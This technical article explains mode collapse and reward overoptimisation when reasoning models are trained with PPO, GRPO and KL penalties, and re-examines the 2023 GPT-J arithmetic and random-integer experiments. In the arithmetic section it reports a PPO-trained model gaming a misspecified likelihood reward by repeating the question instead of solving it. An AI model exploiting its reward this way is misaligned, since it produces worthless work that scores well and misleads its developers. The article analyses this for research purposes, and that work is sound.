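# Mode collapse and reward overoptimisation in reasoning models trained with PPO

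## Background: reasoning as sampling, and training by reward

Mode collapse and reward overoptimisation are two failures of reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system tries things out and adjusts its behaviour according to a numerical reward. Developers use these methods to improve the reasoning of language models. The model writes many responses to a problem, an automatic score rates them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely. In mode collapse, the model puts most of its probability on a few ways of answering, even though other good ones exist. In overoptimisation, training continues past the point where a higher score means a better answer. The algorithm most closely tied to both failures is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which researchers at OpenAI published in 2017.

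A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To produce a response, the model repeatedly draws a token from these probabilities and appends it to the text. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, which reinforcement learning researchers call a policy. The diversity of the model's responses depends on how the policy spreads probability over them.

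### Many chains, one answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they commit to an answer. This text is the chain of thought. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, treated it as a latent variable, meaning something that affects the outcome but that the data do not fix. Write X for the question, Y for the answer and Z for the chain of thought between them. The probability of the answer is then a sum over every chain the model might write:

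$$p(Y \mid X) = \sum_Z p(Z \mid X)\, p(Y \mid XZ)$$

The probability of an answer is a sum over reasoning chains, where each chain contributes its own probability multiplied by the probability of the answer given that chain. Several chains can contribute substantially to the sum.

Take the question "What is 48 × 25?", whose answer is 1200. One can split 48 into 40 and 8 and add 1000 to 200. One can take a quarter of 4800. Or one can work out 50 × 25 = 1250 and take away the extra 50. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model behaves as follows before any reinforcement learning:

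| Chain of thought | Chance of writing it | Chance of then answering 1200 | Product | Share of all responses that reach 1200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split 48 into 40 and 8 | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.270 | 54% |
| Quarter of 4800 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.135 | 27% |
| 50 × 25, less 50 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 9% |
| Muddles and guesses | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.050 | 10% |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.500 | 100% |

Each of the three sound routes is a mode, a distinct region of high-scoring responses. Each region contains many texts because the same route can be worded in countless ways. The boundaries between modes are partly a matter of choice, so a researcher who counts solution methods and one who counts different valid answers can disagree about whether a model has collapsed.

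The last column of the table gives the distribution that Hu and colleagues wanted to sample from. It is the posterior, the distribution over chains once the answer is known:

$$p(Z \mid X, Y) = \frac{p(XZY)}{\sum_{Z'} p(XZ'Y)} \propto p(XZY)$$

Here XZY is the question, the chain and the answer joined into one text. The target distribution weights each chain that explains the answer in proportion to the probability the model assigns to the whole text. A chain can have a high probability without being correct. In the example, the muddles and guesses hold a tenth of the posterior because some of them reach 1200 anyway.

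Scoring a chain against this target is easy and only requires running the model once over the joined text and multiplying the token probabilities. Sampling is harder because a language model generates text from left to right. Drawing the first token of Z from the posterior requires, for each candidate token, the total probability of all continuations that end in Y. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^470 possible chains of 100 tokens.

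A crude way to sample from the posterior is to have the model write chains and answers freely, then keep only the chains that end in Y. The kept chains follow the posterior exactly. In the example, this takes two attempts per kept chain on average, because p(Y|X) is 0.5. It takes a million on a question that the model gets right once in a million attempts, and on a new question Y isn't known, so there is nothing to check the answers against. Hu and colleagues also considered Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves step by step from one candidate text to the next. They judged it hard to design for distributions with several modes, and possibly far too slow on each new input. They instead proposed training the model to draw from the posterior directly, with a method called a generative flow network, or GFlowNet.

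### One step of PPO

Reinforcement learning instead trains the policy to maximise its average reward. If a response earns 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise, that average is p(Y|X), the total of 0.500 at the foot of the table. Training raises this total, but the objective does not specify how it is split among the routes, so the split depends on the updates.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed PPO for simulated robots and Atari games. When PPO is applied to a language model, the state s is the text so far, the action a is the next token, and an episode is one response. At the start of each training step, a frozen copy of the current policy, written π_old, generates responses to a batch of prompts. A reward function then scores each response, usually with one number given at the final token.

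Next the algorithm has to work out which tokens deserve credit. PPO uses a second network for this, the value model, which predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The advantage Â of a token is the amount by which things turned out better than the prediction. If the value model expects 0.5 halfway through a response and the answer turns out right, the advantage there is +0.5 in the simplest version; if the answer is wrong, it is −0.5. (Most implementations use a smoother version, generalised advantage estimation, which combines prediction errors over many tokens.)

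The policy now changes, and PPO keeps track of how far it has moved on each sampled token by means of a probability ratio:

$$r_t(\theta) = \frac{p_t(\theta)}{p_t^{\,\text{old}}}$$

The numerator is the probability that the current policy gives to the sampled token at position t, and the denominator is the probability that π_old gave it. The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters, and π_θ for the current policy. Before the first update the two policies are identical and the ratio is 1. PPO then maximises the average, over all sampled tokens, of the clipped objective:

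$$\min\left(r_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t(\theta),\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)$$

If ε is 0.2, the value Schulman and colleagues suggested, and a token that had probability 0.30 has a positive advantage, raising its probability improves the objective until it reaches 0.36, where the ratio is 1.2. Beyond that the objective is flat and the token contributes no gradient. For a token with a negative advantage, the objective is flat below 0.24. If a token with a positive advantage has become less likely, even much less likely, the unclipped term is smaller than the clipped one. The formula takes the minimum of the two, so the gradient that raises the token's probability is not reduced by clipping. Clipping removes the incentive to move a probability past these boundaries, but it doesn't set a hard limit, because all tokens share the same parameters and an update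 made for one can move another past its boundary.

Finally, the optimiser adjusts the policy by gradient ascent, sometimes with several passes over the same batch, and trains the value model to predict more accurately. The updated policy becomes the new π_old, and the cycle repeats.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. The average score was 0.82 with ε at 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping or any other restraint. This is good evidence that some restraint matters when an algorithm reuses its data many times, but it applies less directly to language models, where developers often do not reuse the data. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models after their initial training, points out that many runs of PPO and its relatives take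 one gradient step per batch. The ratio is then still 1 at that step, so clipping has no effect. But some runs do take more steps. The open model Tülu 3 used four update iterations per batch at its smaller sizes and one at its largest, and a variant called DAPO used sixteen gradient steps. Clipping can therefore explain mode collapse only where the policy has changed since it generated the samples.

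### GRPO and answers that a program can check

The value model is expensive, being typically about as large as the policy. It is also awkward to train, because the reward usually arrives only at the last token while the prediction has to be accurate at every one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, removed it. The replacement, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, samples a group of G responses to the same question and compares them with each other:

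$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

In this formula, r_i is the reward of the i-th response, not a probability ratio. Suppose two of eight responses to the multiplication question are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, their rewards are equal and the group has no effect on the reward part of the update.

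When the reward depends only on the finished response, every token in it receives the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct solution gets as much credit as the decisive step. With PPO's value model, the two can in principle receive different advantages. The rest of the algorithm, including the probability ratio and clipping, is the same as in PPO.

The first GRPO run trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 144,000 mathematics questions, with 64 responses to each. It made a single update after each round of sampling, so the clip had no effect. Its rewards came from a learned reward model, a network trained to rate solutions. Many later reasoning runs use a simpler method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check accepts or rejects each response. For arithmetic, a program extracts the final number and compares it with the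 known answer. For code, it runs the function against a set of tests. Lambert, who worked on the project that introduced the term, names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as the first models trained successfully this way.

GRPO works well with RLVR because checking 64 short answers takes little compute and a group of mixed results gives a usable comparison. The memory saved by omitting the value model also mattered, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the omitted model by its size. DeepSeek-R1 then applied GRPO at larger scale. *Every Step Counts* (2026), which trains models to turn questions into database queries, left out PPO and used only reinforcement learning baselines without a value model, citing training efficiency. For these reasons, most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 about collapse in reasoning models comes from GRPO and its variants, even where the discussion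 refers to PPO.

How much the difference between PPO and GRPO matters depends on the finding. *OR Else* (2026), which proposes a substitute for the clip, notes that the advantage estimator and the loss that uses it are separate design choices. Results that depend on the clipped loss, or on maximising average reward, should hold for both algorithms under comparable conditions. If a result depends on dividing by the group's standard deviation, it applies to GRPO and should not be extended to PPO without a test.

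### The penalty and the proxy

The clip restrains each step relative to the policy that wrote the latest samples. It does nothing to stop a thousand small steps in the same direction. For that, developers may add a KL penalty, which ties the policy to a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \text{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

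where x is the prompt, y a response, and β sets the strength of the charge. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, is the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows when the policy favours responses that the reference model finds unlikely. PPO for language models traditionally subtracts the charge from the reward token by token, whereas GRPO puts it straight into the loss.

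The penalty can be small. If each route in the multiplication example is a single chain, and the policy collapses entirely onto the first one, whose probability was 0.30, the divergence is log(1/0.30), about 1.2. With β at 0.04, the coefficient in *DeepSeekMath*, a PPO-style penalty would subtract about 0.05 from an average reward that has risen from 0.5 to 0.9. A larger β would subtract more, and any positive β changes which policy is best. But many reasoning runs have no penalty. Lambert lists Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1 among those that dropped it, and gives two reasons: the runs had grown longer, and checked rewards seemed less prone to overoptimisation than learned ones.

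That second reason depends on what the reward is meant to measure. The proxy reward is the score used in training, and the true reward is the quality that score is meant to represent. For a chatbot, the proxy might be a network's prediction of which reply people would prefer. For arithmetic, it is a program that compares two numbers. The program is a safe way to check the number itself, but if the true reward is sound reasoning, it gives a lucky guess of 1200 the same score as a careful derivation.

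A proxy reward is misspecified if it ranks some worse responses above, or level with, better ones. Statisticians also call a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the target distribution, and some papers on language models use the word this way. "Limited model family" is a clearer name for that case. For example, a network too small to carry out the "50 × 25, less 50" route could never match the last column of the table, however good its reward. More parameters can fix a limited family, but under a misspecified reward they may only help the model fit the wrong target more closely.

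Hu and colleagues assume the larger family when they note that their training loss can reach zero "given enough model capacity". They use the term overoptimisation to mean overoptimisation of the reward. In their arithmetic experiment, the model that supplied the scores could not distinguish good chains of thought from bad ones.

Hu and colleagues (2023) wrote that PPO and similar methods do not aim to model the full diversity of the target distribution, and that the policies they learn "settle around a small number of modes". They argued that a misspecified target makes this worse and produces an overoptimised sampler, a policy whose responses score highly because they exploit errors in the score. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) make a similar but milder criticism in *GFlowRL*, a Microsoft Research paper on an alternative method. They write that PPO, GRPO and their variants concentrate probability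 on high-reward modes and often lose diversity of solutions as a result.

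## The 2023 experiments that posed the problem

Hu and colleagues based this criticism partly on two experiments with an instruction-tuned version of GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters. They asked the model for random numbers in one experiment and for sums worked out step by step in the other. In both, they compared PPO with GFlowNet training, which is designed to make the probability of each text proportional to its reward. GPT-J is weak by present standards, but the tasks are simple enough to work out each method's training target by hand.

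### Random integers

The prompt was "The following is a random integer drawn uniformly between 0 and 100:". Before any further training, GPT-J's answers were far from uniform. Their KL divergence from the uniform distribution was 3.37, where 0 means perfectly even and 4.62, the natural logarithm of 101, means the same number every time. A model that chose evenly among only three or four numbers would score about the same. Hu and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may be part of the cause, along with the training text, in which numbers beginning with 1 are especially common.

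They then trained the model with PPO, penalising any output that was not a number in the range and rewarding all valid numbers equally. Most of the outputs became valid, but the distribution stayed highly skewed. As an invented example, suppose the model answers 42 in 30% of cases and 83 in 0.1%. Once nearly every output is valid, both answers earn the reward that the value model predicts, so both have an advantage of about zero. On average, the updates then make neither number more or less likely.

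The GFlowNet objective trains the model to give equally rewarded outcomes equal probabilities. After this training, the divergence measured on 512,000 samples was 9.75·10⁻⁵, about what an exactly uniform sampler would get, since even its samples are slightly uneven by chance. With K possible outcomes and N draws, a uniform sampler's measured divergence averages about (K − 1)/2N, which here is 100/1,024,000, or 9.8·10⁻⁵.

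GPT-J's answers were already skewed before PPO training, so this experiment is evidence that PPO can fail to restore diversity, and weaker evidence that PPO destroys it. Hu and colleagues chart the PPO model's answers but give no divergence for them, so it is hard to judge how far the skew grew or shrank. It also seems a little unfair to call the result a failure of optimisation, since PPO's objective did not require a uniform distribution. As Hu and colleagues acknowledge, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given examples, could also have solved the task, because uniform random integers are easy to generate, whereas good samples from the posterior over chains of thought are much harder to obtain.

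### Arithmetic with a calculator

The arithmetic experiment used questions with only addition and subtraction, such as "9 + 4 - 8 = ?". Whenever the model wrote an equals sign, a calculator evaluated the expression just before it and inserted the result. The calculator accepted only two numbers at a time, so the model had to write "9 + 4 =", receive 13, and then write "13 - 8 =". The calculator did the arithmetic, but the model had to plan the steps and keep track of which numbers it had used.

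The training set had 1,000 questions with answers, and each question contained three or four numbers. Hu and colleagues tested the models on new questions of the same lengths and on questions with five numbers.

The reward for a chain was the likelihood that the base model assigned to the question, the chain and the correct answer joined into one text. No program checked the model's answers during training. The base model sometimes assigned very high likelihoods to incorrect chains, so Hu and colleagues put three worked examples before the text when scoring it, which they said helped "to some extent".

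The PPO run had the usual restraints: a clip range of 0.2, four passes over each batch, and a KL penalty whose coefficient started at 0.2 and adapted during training. Accuracy on the test questions, in per cent, was as follows:

| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no examples in the prompt | 10.2 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| Base model, 20 examples in the prompt | 35.5 ± 1.9 | 21.0 ± 1.4 | 10.5 ± 0.9 |
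| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1 ± 1.3 | 19.6 ± 2.2 | 12.8 ± 5.7 |
| PPO | 30.6 ± 4.1 | 13.7 ± 4.1 | 5.6 ± 3.1 |
| GFlowNet fine-tuning | 95.2 ± 1.3 | 75.4 ± 2.9 | 40.7 ± 9.1 |

PPO tripled the base model's accuracy on the shortest questions, but it did worse than putting 20 worked examples in the prompt without any training. The GFlowNet was far more accurate than the other methods, especially on questions with four or five numbers, where supervised fine-tuning had done poorly.

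These figures don't measure diversity. Hu and colleagues combined several sampled answers per question for every method. For the GFlowNet, they drew ten samples at a temperature of 0.1, at which a model nearly always picks the most probable token. A model with one reliable way of reaching the answer would score as well as a model with five.

### What the PPO model wrote

Hu and colleagues showed three outputs from the PPO model beside the GFlowNet's, with the log reward of each. The last column below gives the ratio of the two rewards.

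| Question | PPO output | Log reward | Steps in the GFlowNet output | Log reward | Reward ratio, PPO to GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 - 9 + 8 | 1 - 9 - 8 | −13.17 | 1 - 9 = -8, then -8 + 8 = 0 | −27.75 | about 2 million |
| 8 + 7 + 2 + 7 | 8+7+2+7 | −2.39 | 8 + 7 = 15, then 15 + 2 = 17, then 17 + 7 = 24 | −11.72 | about 11,000 |
| 7 - 5 + 8 - 0 - 6 | 7 - 5 + | −1.22 | 7 - 5 = 2, then 2 + 8 = 10, then 10 - 0 = 10, then 10 - 6 = 4 | −7.99 | about 870 |

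(The first question may contain a misprint. In the slides that Hu and colleagues presented in 2024 it is 1 - 9 - 8, with the same two rewards, which would make the PPO output an exact copy.)

In the second row, the PPO model only repeats the question. It writes no equals sign, so it never calls the calculator. Every step of the GFlowNet's chain is correct. The log rewards differ by 11.72 − 2.39 = 9.33, so the reward is badly misspecified, being about 11,000 (e^9.33) times higher for the useless repetition than for the correct solution.

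The base model assigns a higher likelihood to more predictable text, and repetition is very predictable. The correct chain is also much longer, and each extra token multiplies the likelihood by a number no greater than 1. The reward includes the probability of the correct answer after the chain, which should be low when the chain is useless. But for a total log reward of −2.39, that probability must have been at least e^−2.39, or 9%, so skipping the work reduced the reward by less than writing something short and predictable increased it.

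The KL penalty probably gave little protection here, because a language model tends to assign high probability to repetition whether or not its prompt contains worked examples.

Hu and colleagues describe the result as overoptimisation, and the samples do show a policy exploiting errors in its score. But they reported accuracy only at the end of training, and finding where overoptimisation begins requires measurements during training, which other researchers have made. On the three-number questions, the PPO model's final accuracy was well above the base model's, so the proxy may have been useful for at least part of the run.

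### Was it the matching?

Hu and colleagues attribute the GFlowNet's success to its objective. They argue that matching the entire distribution keeps it from collapsing onto a single mode of the reward and so makes it robust to errors in the reward. Their own sample table is hard to reconcile with this explanation.

A model that matched the reward exactly would write each chain with probability proportional to its reward. For 8 + 7 + 2 + 7, it would repeat the question about 11,000 times for every time it wrote the correct chain in the table. Adding the numbers in a different order gives other correct chains, but it would take thousands of them with similar rewards to be as likely, in total, as that one repetition. Unlike pure maximisation, matching preserves some probability for the correct answer, which helps if someone can draw many samples and pick out the good ones. It helps very little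 when the model answers from ten samples at a low temperature.

The training schedule strengthened the preference. Hu and colleagues raised the reward to the power 1/T and lowered T, the reward temperature, from 1.1 to 0.5. At 0.5 the rewards are squared, so a ratio of 11,000 to 1 becomes more than 100 million to 1.

The explanation could still hold if limits on length or format ruled out the repetition. The GFlowNet's settings required chains of 5 to 20 tokens, which would plausibly exclude "7 - 5 +". But "8 + 7 + 2 + 7" has seven symbols, well within that range. All the methods could write only numbers and operators, but a repetition contains nothing else. Hu and colleagues mention no rule that every chain must contain an equals sign.

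So the GFlowNet wrote correct chains although its target distribution gave them very little weight, most likely because it had not yet learned to match that distribution. It trained for 1,000 steps on chains it had sampled or stored, and a policy can fit those well while matching the target poorly on texts that rarely appear in training. If so, a longer run or a more thorough search might have made the model worse.

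The GFlowNet's mistakes are also evidence against its robustness. On longer questions it sometimes left out a number or miscopied a number or sign. For 7 + 3 + 4 - 9 + 9, it dropped the last 9 and answered 5 instead of 14. Hu and colleagues suspect that the base model scored these flawed chains as highly as correct ones, so the GFlowNet learned to produce them, as one would expect of a distribution matcher trained on a faulty reward.

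Hu and colleagues cite a theorem from *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) for their general claim of robustness. Maximum entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for randomness in the policy's choices, and the GFlowNet loss that Hu and colleagues used is equivalent to a known objective of this kind. The theorem guarantees good performance on a range of rewards besides the one used in training, if they are "not too much smaller than the original reward function". Eysenbach and Levine derive a worst case of r − log π, where r is the training reward and π is the probability of the chosen action. When the action is a token, π is at most 1, so this worst case is never below r.

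The guarantee therefore helps little when the training reward is far too high for a worthless response, as it was for the repetitions. Eysenbach and Levine also stress that robustness requires a relatively large weight on the randomness bonus, and lowering the reward temperature to 0.5 reduces that weight.

### The fifty demonstrations

There is a more ordinary explanation for much of the GFlowNet's lead. Besides the 1,000 questions with answers, Hu and colleagues had 50 demonstrations with correct chains written out. They put these into the GFlowNet's replay buffer, a store of past chains from which training draws repeatedly. They also tried the method with fewer demonstrations, and accuracy (in per cent) depended heavily on the number:

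| Length of question | No demonstrations | 10 demonstrations | 25 demonstrations | 50 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 numbers | 22.6 | 58.6 | 48.8 | 95.2 |
| 4 numbers | 5.8 | 52.3 | 56.8 | 75.4 |
| 5 numbers | 3.4 | 20.2 | 24.6 | 40.7 |

Without demonstrations, the GFlowNet scored below PPO at every length. The gaps were only 2 to 8 points and the results look noisy (on three numbers, 25 demonstrations did worse than 10), so this is not good evidence that PPO is the better method. But it leaves little evidence that the GFlowNet objective was better by itself.

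PPO apparently did not get the same help. Hu and colleagues say they used the demonstrations to seed the replay buffer, which PPO does not have because it learns from fresh samples. They do not mention giving the PPO model the demonstrations or any supervised training beforehand. If it received neither, the main table compares a GFlowNet that was given 50 correct solutions with a PPO model that had to find one on its own.

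Hu and colleagues attribute the poor result without seeds to exploration, because good chains are hard to find by chance. This explanation is convincing, and it applies equally to PPO. A fairer comparison would fine-tune the model on the 50 demonstrations before continuing with PPO. PPO might have built on the demonstrations, or it might have unlearned them because the reward was so much higher for repetition.

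The demonstrations don't explain the whole result either. Supervised fine-tuning also learned from written-out chains but reached only 19.6% on four numbers, compared with 75.4% for the seeded GFlowNet, so training on the reward as well evidently helped. The experiment can't separate the effect of the matching objective from the effect of practice on another 1,000 questions with good examples still in the buffer.

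Seeding has helped in other settings too. When Hu and colleagues trained GPT-J to classify sentences from film reviews as objective or subjective, they filled the buffer with explanations the model had generated. Leaving these out lowered accuracy by 7 to 12 points. *GFlowPO* (2026), which uses a GFlowNet to search for better prompts, compared runs with and without a filled buffer at the start, keeping the total number of sampled prompts equal. The filled buffer gave higher average accuracy, and raised accuracy from 80% to 88% on the task of telling causes from effects.

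GFlowNet training has not always kept its lead over supervised fine-tuning. *Proof Flow* (2024) applied a similar method to a small model that writes formal mathematical proofs. The GFlowNet-trained model solved substantially more problems than the base model, but supervised fine-tuning matched or exceeded it. Later work such as *FlowRL* (2025) has applied distribution matching to long chains of thought, where the comparison with reward maximisation is more relevant to current models.

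In both 2023 experiments, the two algorithms being compared also had different objectives, and PPO can optimise objectives other than reward alone. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) had already shown that maximising reward alone collapses a language model's distribution, while adding a KL penalty turns the problem into approximating a Bayesian posterior, the kind of distribution Hu and colleagues wanted to sample from.

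Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling*, adapted PPO to sample in proportion to reward. The first GFlowNet paper, in 2021, had tried PPO and reported mode collapse. Zykova-Myzina and colleagues attribute this to the lack of an entropy term and of intermediate rewards that correct for objects that can be built in several ways. Text written from left to right can be built in only one order, so those intermediate rewards are zero and only the entropy term matters. Their corrected version learned faster than standard GFlowNet methods on tasks ranging from artificial test functions to molecular graphs.

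Adding an entropy term would make the uniform distribution the optimum for PPO as well in the integer task. In the arithmetic task, it would give PPO the same faulty target as the GFlowNet, and the repetition would still be 11,000 times as probable as the correct chain.

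## What the training objective asks for

PPO and GRPO only approximate the policy that maximises their objective. If that optimal policy is narrow, a better optimiser will make mode collapse worse. If it is broad, the collapse must come from the updates or from the limits of the model.

### Ties between correct answers

With a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty, as in many reasoning runs, the objective is the total probability of all correct responses. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that every policy that writes only correct responses reaches the maximum of 1. In the multiplication example, a model that never makes a mistake scores 1 whether it always splits 48 into 40 and 8, uses the three sound routes equally often, or uses them in any other proportions. Once all the probability is on correct responses, the objective gives no gradient that would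 favour one of these policies over another.

The collapse that Korbak and Perez derived for unpenalised reward is complete only if a single response has the highest reward. They point out that perfect exploration and a perfect reward would not prevent it. When several responses share the top score, their argument implies only that all the probability goes to those responses. Pass/fail rewards usually produce such ties, but adding even a small bonus for brevity may make the shortest correct response the only optimum.

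So an unpenalised pass/fail objective permits collapse without requiring it.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

A KL penalty breaks the tie. For one prompt, the task is to choose the probabilities π(y) that maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y) R(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard derivation, which uses a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint. Differentiating with respect to each π(y) and setting the result to zero gives

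$$R(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Apart from λ, the left side is the net benefit of giving response y slightly more probability: its reward, less the increase in the penalty. At the optimum this benefit is the same for every response. Otherwise, moving some probability from one response to another would raise the total. Solving for π(y) gives

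$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{C}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \exp\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where C is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and rescales. Statisticians call this exponential tilting.

The penalised objective J also has an exact second form:

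$$J(\pi) = \beta \log C - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, so maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the policy's divergence from π*, which makes π* the target of the training. The penalty is a separate divergence that measures how far the policy is from the reference model.

With a pass/fail reward, the target depends on the reference model's success rate. If the reference model is right with probability p, the target is right with probability

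$$\frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{1 - p + p\, e^{1/\beta}}$$

Dymetman (2026) uses this formula in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* to argue that β means little on its own. For a target that is right 90% of the time, β has to be 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time. Two runs with the same β and different starting models therefore have different targets.

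### What happens to the odds

Dividing the target's probability for one response by its probability for another removes the constant C:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \times \exp\left(\frac{R(y_1) - R(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

The odds at the optimum are the reference model's odds times a factor that depends only on the difference in reward and on β. The factor grows very quickly:

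| Difference in reward | β = 0.1 | β = 0.04 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 12 | 22,000 |
| 1 | 22,000 | 72 billion | 3 × 10⁴³ |

A right answer and a wrong one differ by 1 in reward, so even at β = 0.1 the penalty does little to keep wrong answers probable, which is what a developer wants. But the penalty can also fail to preserve a good answer whose reward is only slightly lower than another's. At β = 0.01, a difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-reward answer by e^10, or about 22,000. If the reference model gives the two answers equal probability, the optimum gives the lower-reward one almost none. Such differences arise whenever a learned reward model grades solutions on a continuous scale, or when developers add rewards for length or format.

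When two responses earn equal rewards, the factor is 1 at any β, so the optimum keeps the reference model's odds between them. In the multiplication example, the reference model splits 48 six times as often as it computes 50 × 25 and subtracts 50. Both routes succeed equally often, so the odds among correct responses remain six to one. Lowering β makes wrong answers rarer but doesn't change that ratio. Similarly, if GPT-J had been 300 times as likely to produce one valid number as another in the random-integer task, a KL-penalised optimum would have been too.

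GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues base their diagnosis on these two facts in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025), a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference. They argue that common settings, meaning a small β and equal rewards for correct answers, tend to specify a target distribution with most of its probability in one region. Collapse is then "the natural result of correctly matching the optimal target distribution", as they put it, whichever algorithm optimises the objective. They add that an entropy bonus does not solve the problem, because it is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference model, and differences in reward still have exponential effects. Their remedy changes the rewards so that good answers become equally likely at the optimum.

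For unequal rewards this diagnosis seems clearly right, and the table provides most of the proof. For equal rewards, whether it is right depends on the reference model, because the optimum spreads its correct responses across modes in the same proportions as the reference model. If the reference model puts nearly all its correct responses in one mode, so does the optimum, and training has failed to add diversity rather than removed it. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way to explore rarely used reasoning modes, describes the tilted optimum as suppressing responses in the low-density regions of the reference model. That is too strong for pass/fail rewards, under which the probability of every correct response rises by the same factor, however rare the response was. In the multiplication example that factor is close to 2 at small β.

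There is also a finding that equal rewards and perfect optimisation cannot explain. Lochab and colleagues, like several other groups, start from evidence that training with verifiable rewards often lowers pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct, even as the accuracy of a single response rises. For large k, the trained model sometimes does worse than the reference model. But the target is right more often than the reference model on every question the reference model can ever solve, so its pass@k is higher too, for every k. A policy that matched the target could not lose ground on its training questions. (On new questions the formula guarantees nothing.)

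Real policies are probably far from the optimum on hard questions. If the reference model answers a question correctly once in a million attempts, the optimal policy at β = 0.04 would answer it correctly more than 99.99% of the time. But an actual run that samples 64 responses would almost certainly produce no correct one, so the policy would have nothing to learn from.

### Why full support is weak protection

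One reply to GX-Chen and colleagues is that the KL-penalised optimum cannot collapse. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, make this argument about a model they train to write subtly wrong reasoning steps, which a second model learns to detect. They prove that if the reference model gives every possible output some probability, the optimum does too, because each of its probabilities is a positive number multiplied by an exponential, which is never zero. They conclude from this full support that the penalty rules out collapse to a deterministic policy.

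The proof is correct, but an answer with a probability of one in 22,000 is still in the distribution's support. With 64 responses per question, a run would sample that answer about once every 344 groups. Juneja and colleagues themselves remark that the optimum concentrates near the highest-reward outputs as the penalty weakens.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026) turn this remark into a theorem in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*. They define a strategy as a group of responses that the same updates tend to reinforce or suppress together, and find that these groups roughly match human solution methods. For any chosen share below 100%, the optimum gives the best strategy at least that share if its lead in reward, divided by β, exceeds some finite threshold. This holds even though the reference model has full support. The theorem also covers a penalty based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence,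 a symmetric relative of KL. The threshold can be low. If the best strategy starts with 5% of the reference model's probability and β = 0.01, the odds formula shows that a lead of about 0.075 over every other strategy is enough to raise its share to 99%.

Strategies can differ in average reward even when every correct answer earns exactly 1, because some succeed more often than others. How this difference affects the optimum can depend as much on what the policy is able to learn as on the reward. Suppose the model carries out the "split 48" route correctly 90% of the time and the "50 × 25, less 50" route 80% of the time. A policy that could learn to avoid its own mistakes would have no reason to drop either route, and at small β the optimum would change the odds between them only by the ratio of 0.9 to 0.8. If training can change how often the model picks each route but not how reliably it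 executes it, the routes behave like two responses with rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, and at β = 0.01 the odds change by a factor of 22,000.

### When the model cannot match the target

Dymetman's paper is about this kind of limit and begins with the ideal case. As β falls towards zero under a pass/fail reward, the target approaches the reference model restricted to correct answers, with every wrong response removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. Dymetman calls this the filtered model. It is the closest policy to the reference model in KL divergence among those that are always correct. In the multiplication example, it is the posterior that Hu and colleagues wanted to sample from.

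A small penalty can give developers both perfect accuracy and the original variety of correct answers, but Dymetman argues that it fails to do so if the model family is too limited to reproduce the filtered model. The objective J then ranks imperfect policies by their share of valid responses minus β times their divergence from the reference model. As β shrinks, a small lead in validity outweighs any loss of diversity.

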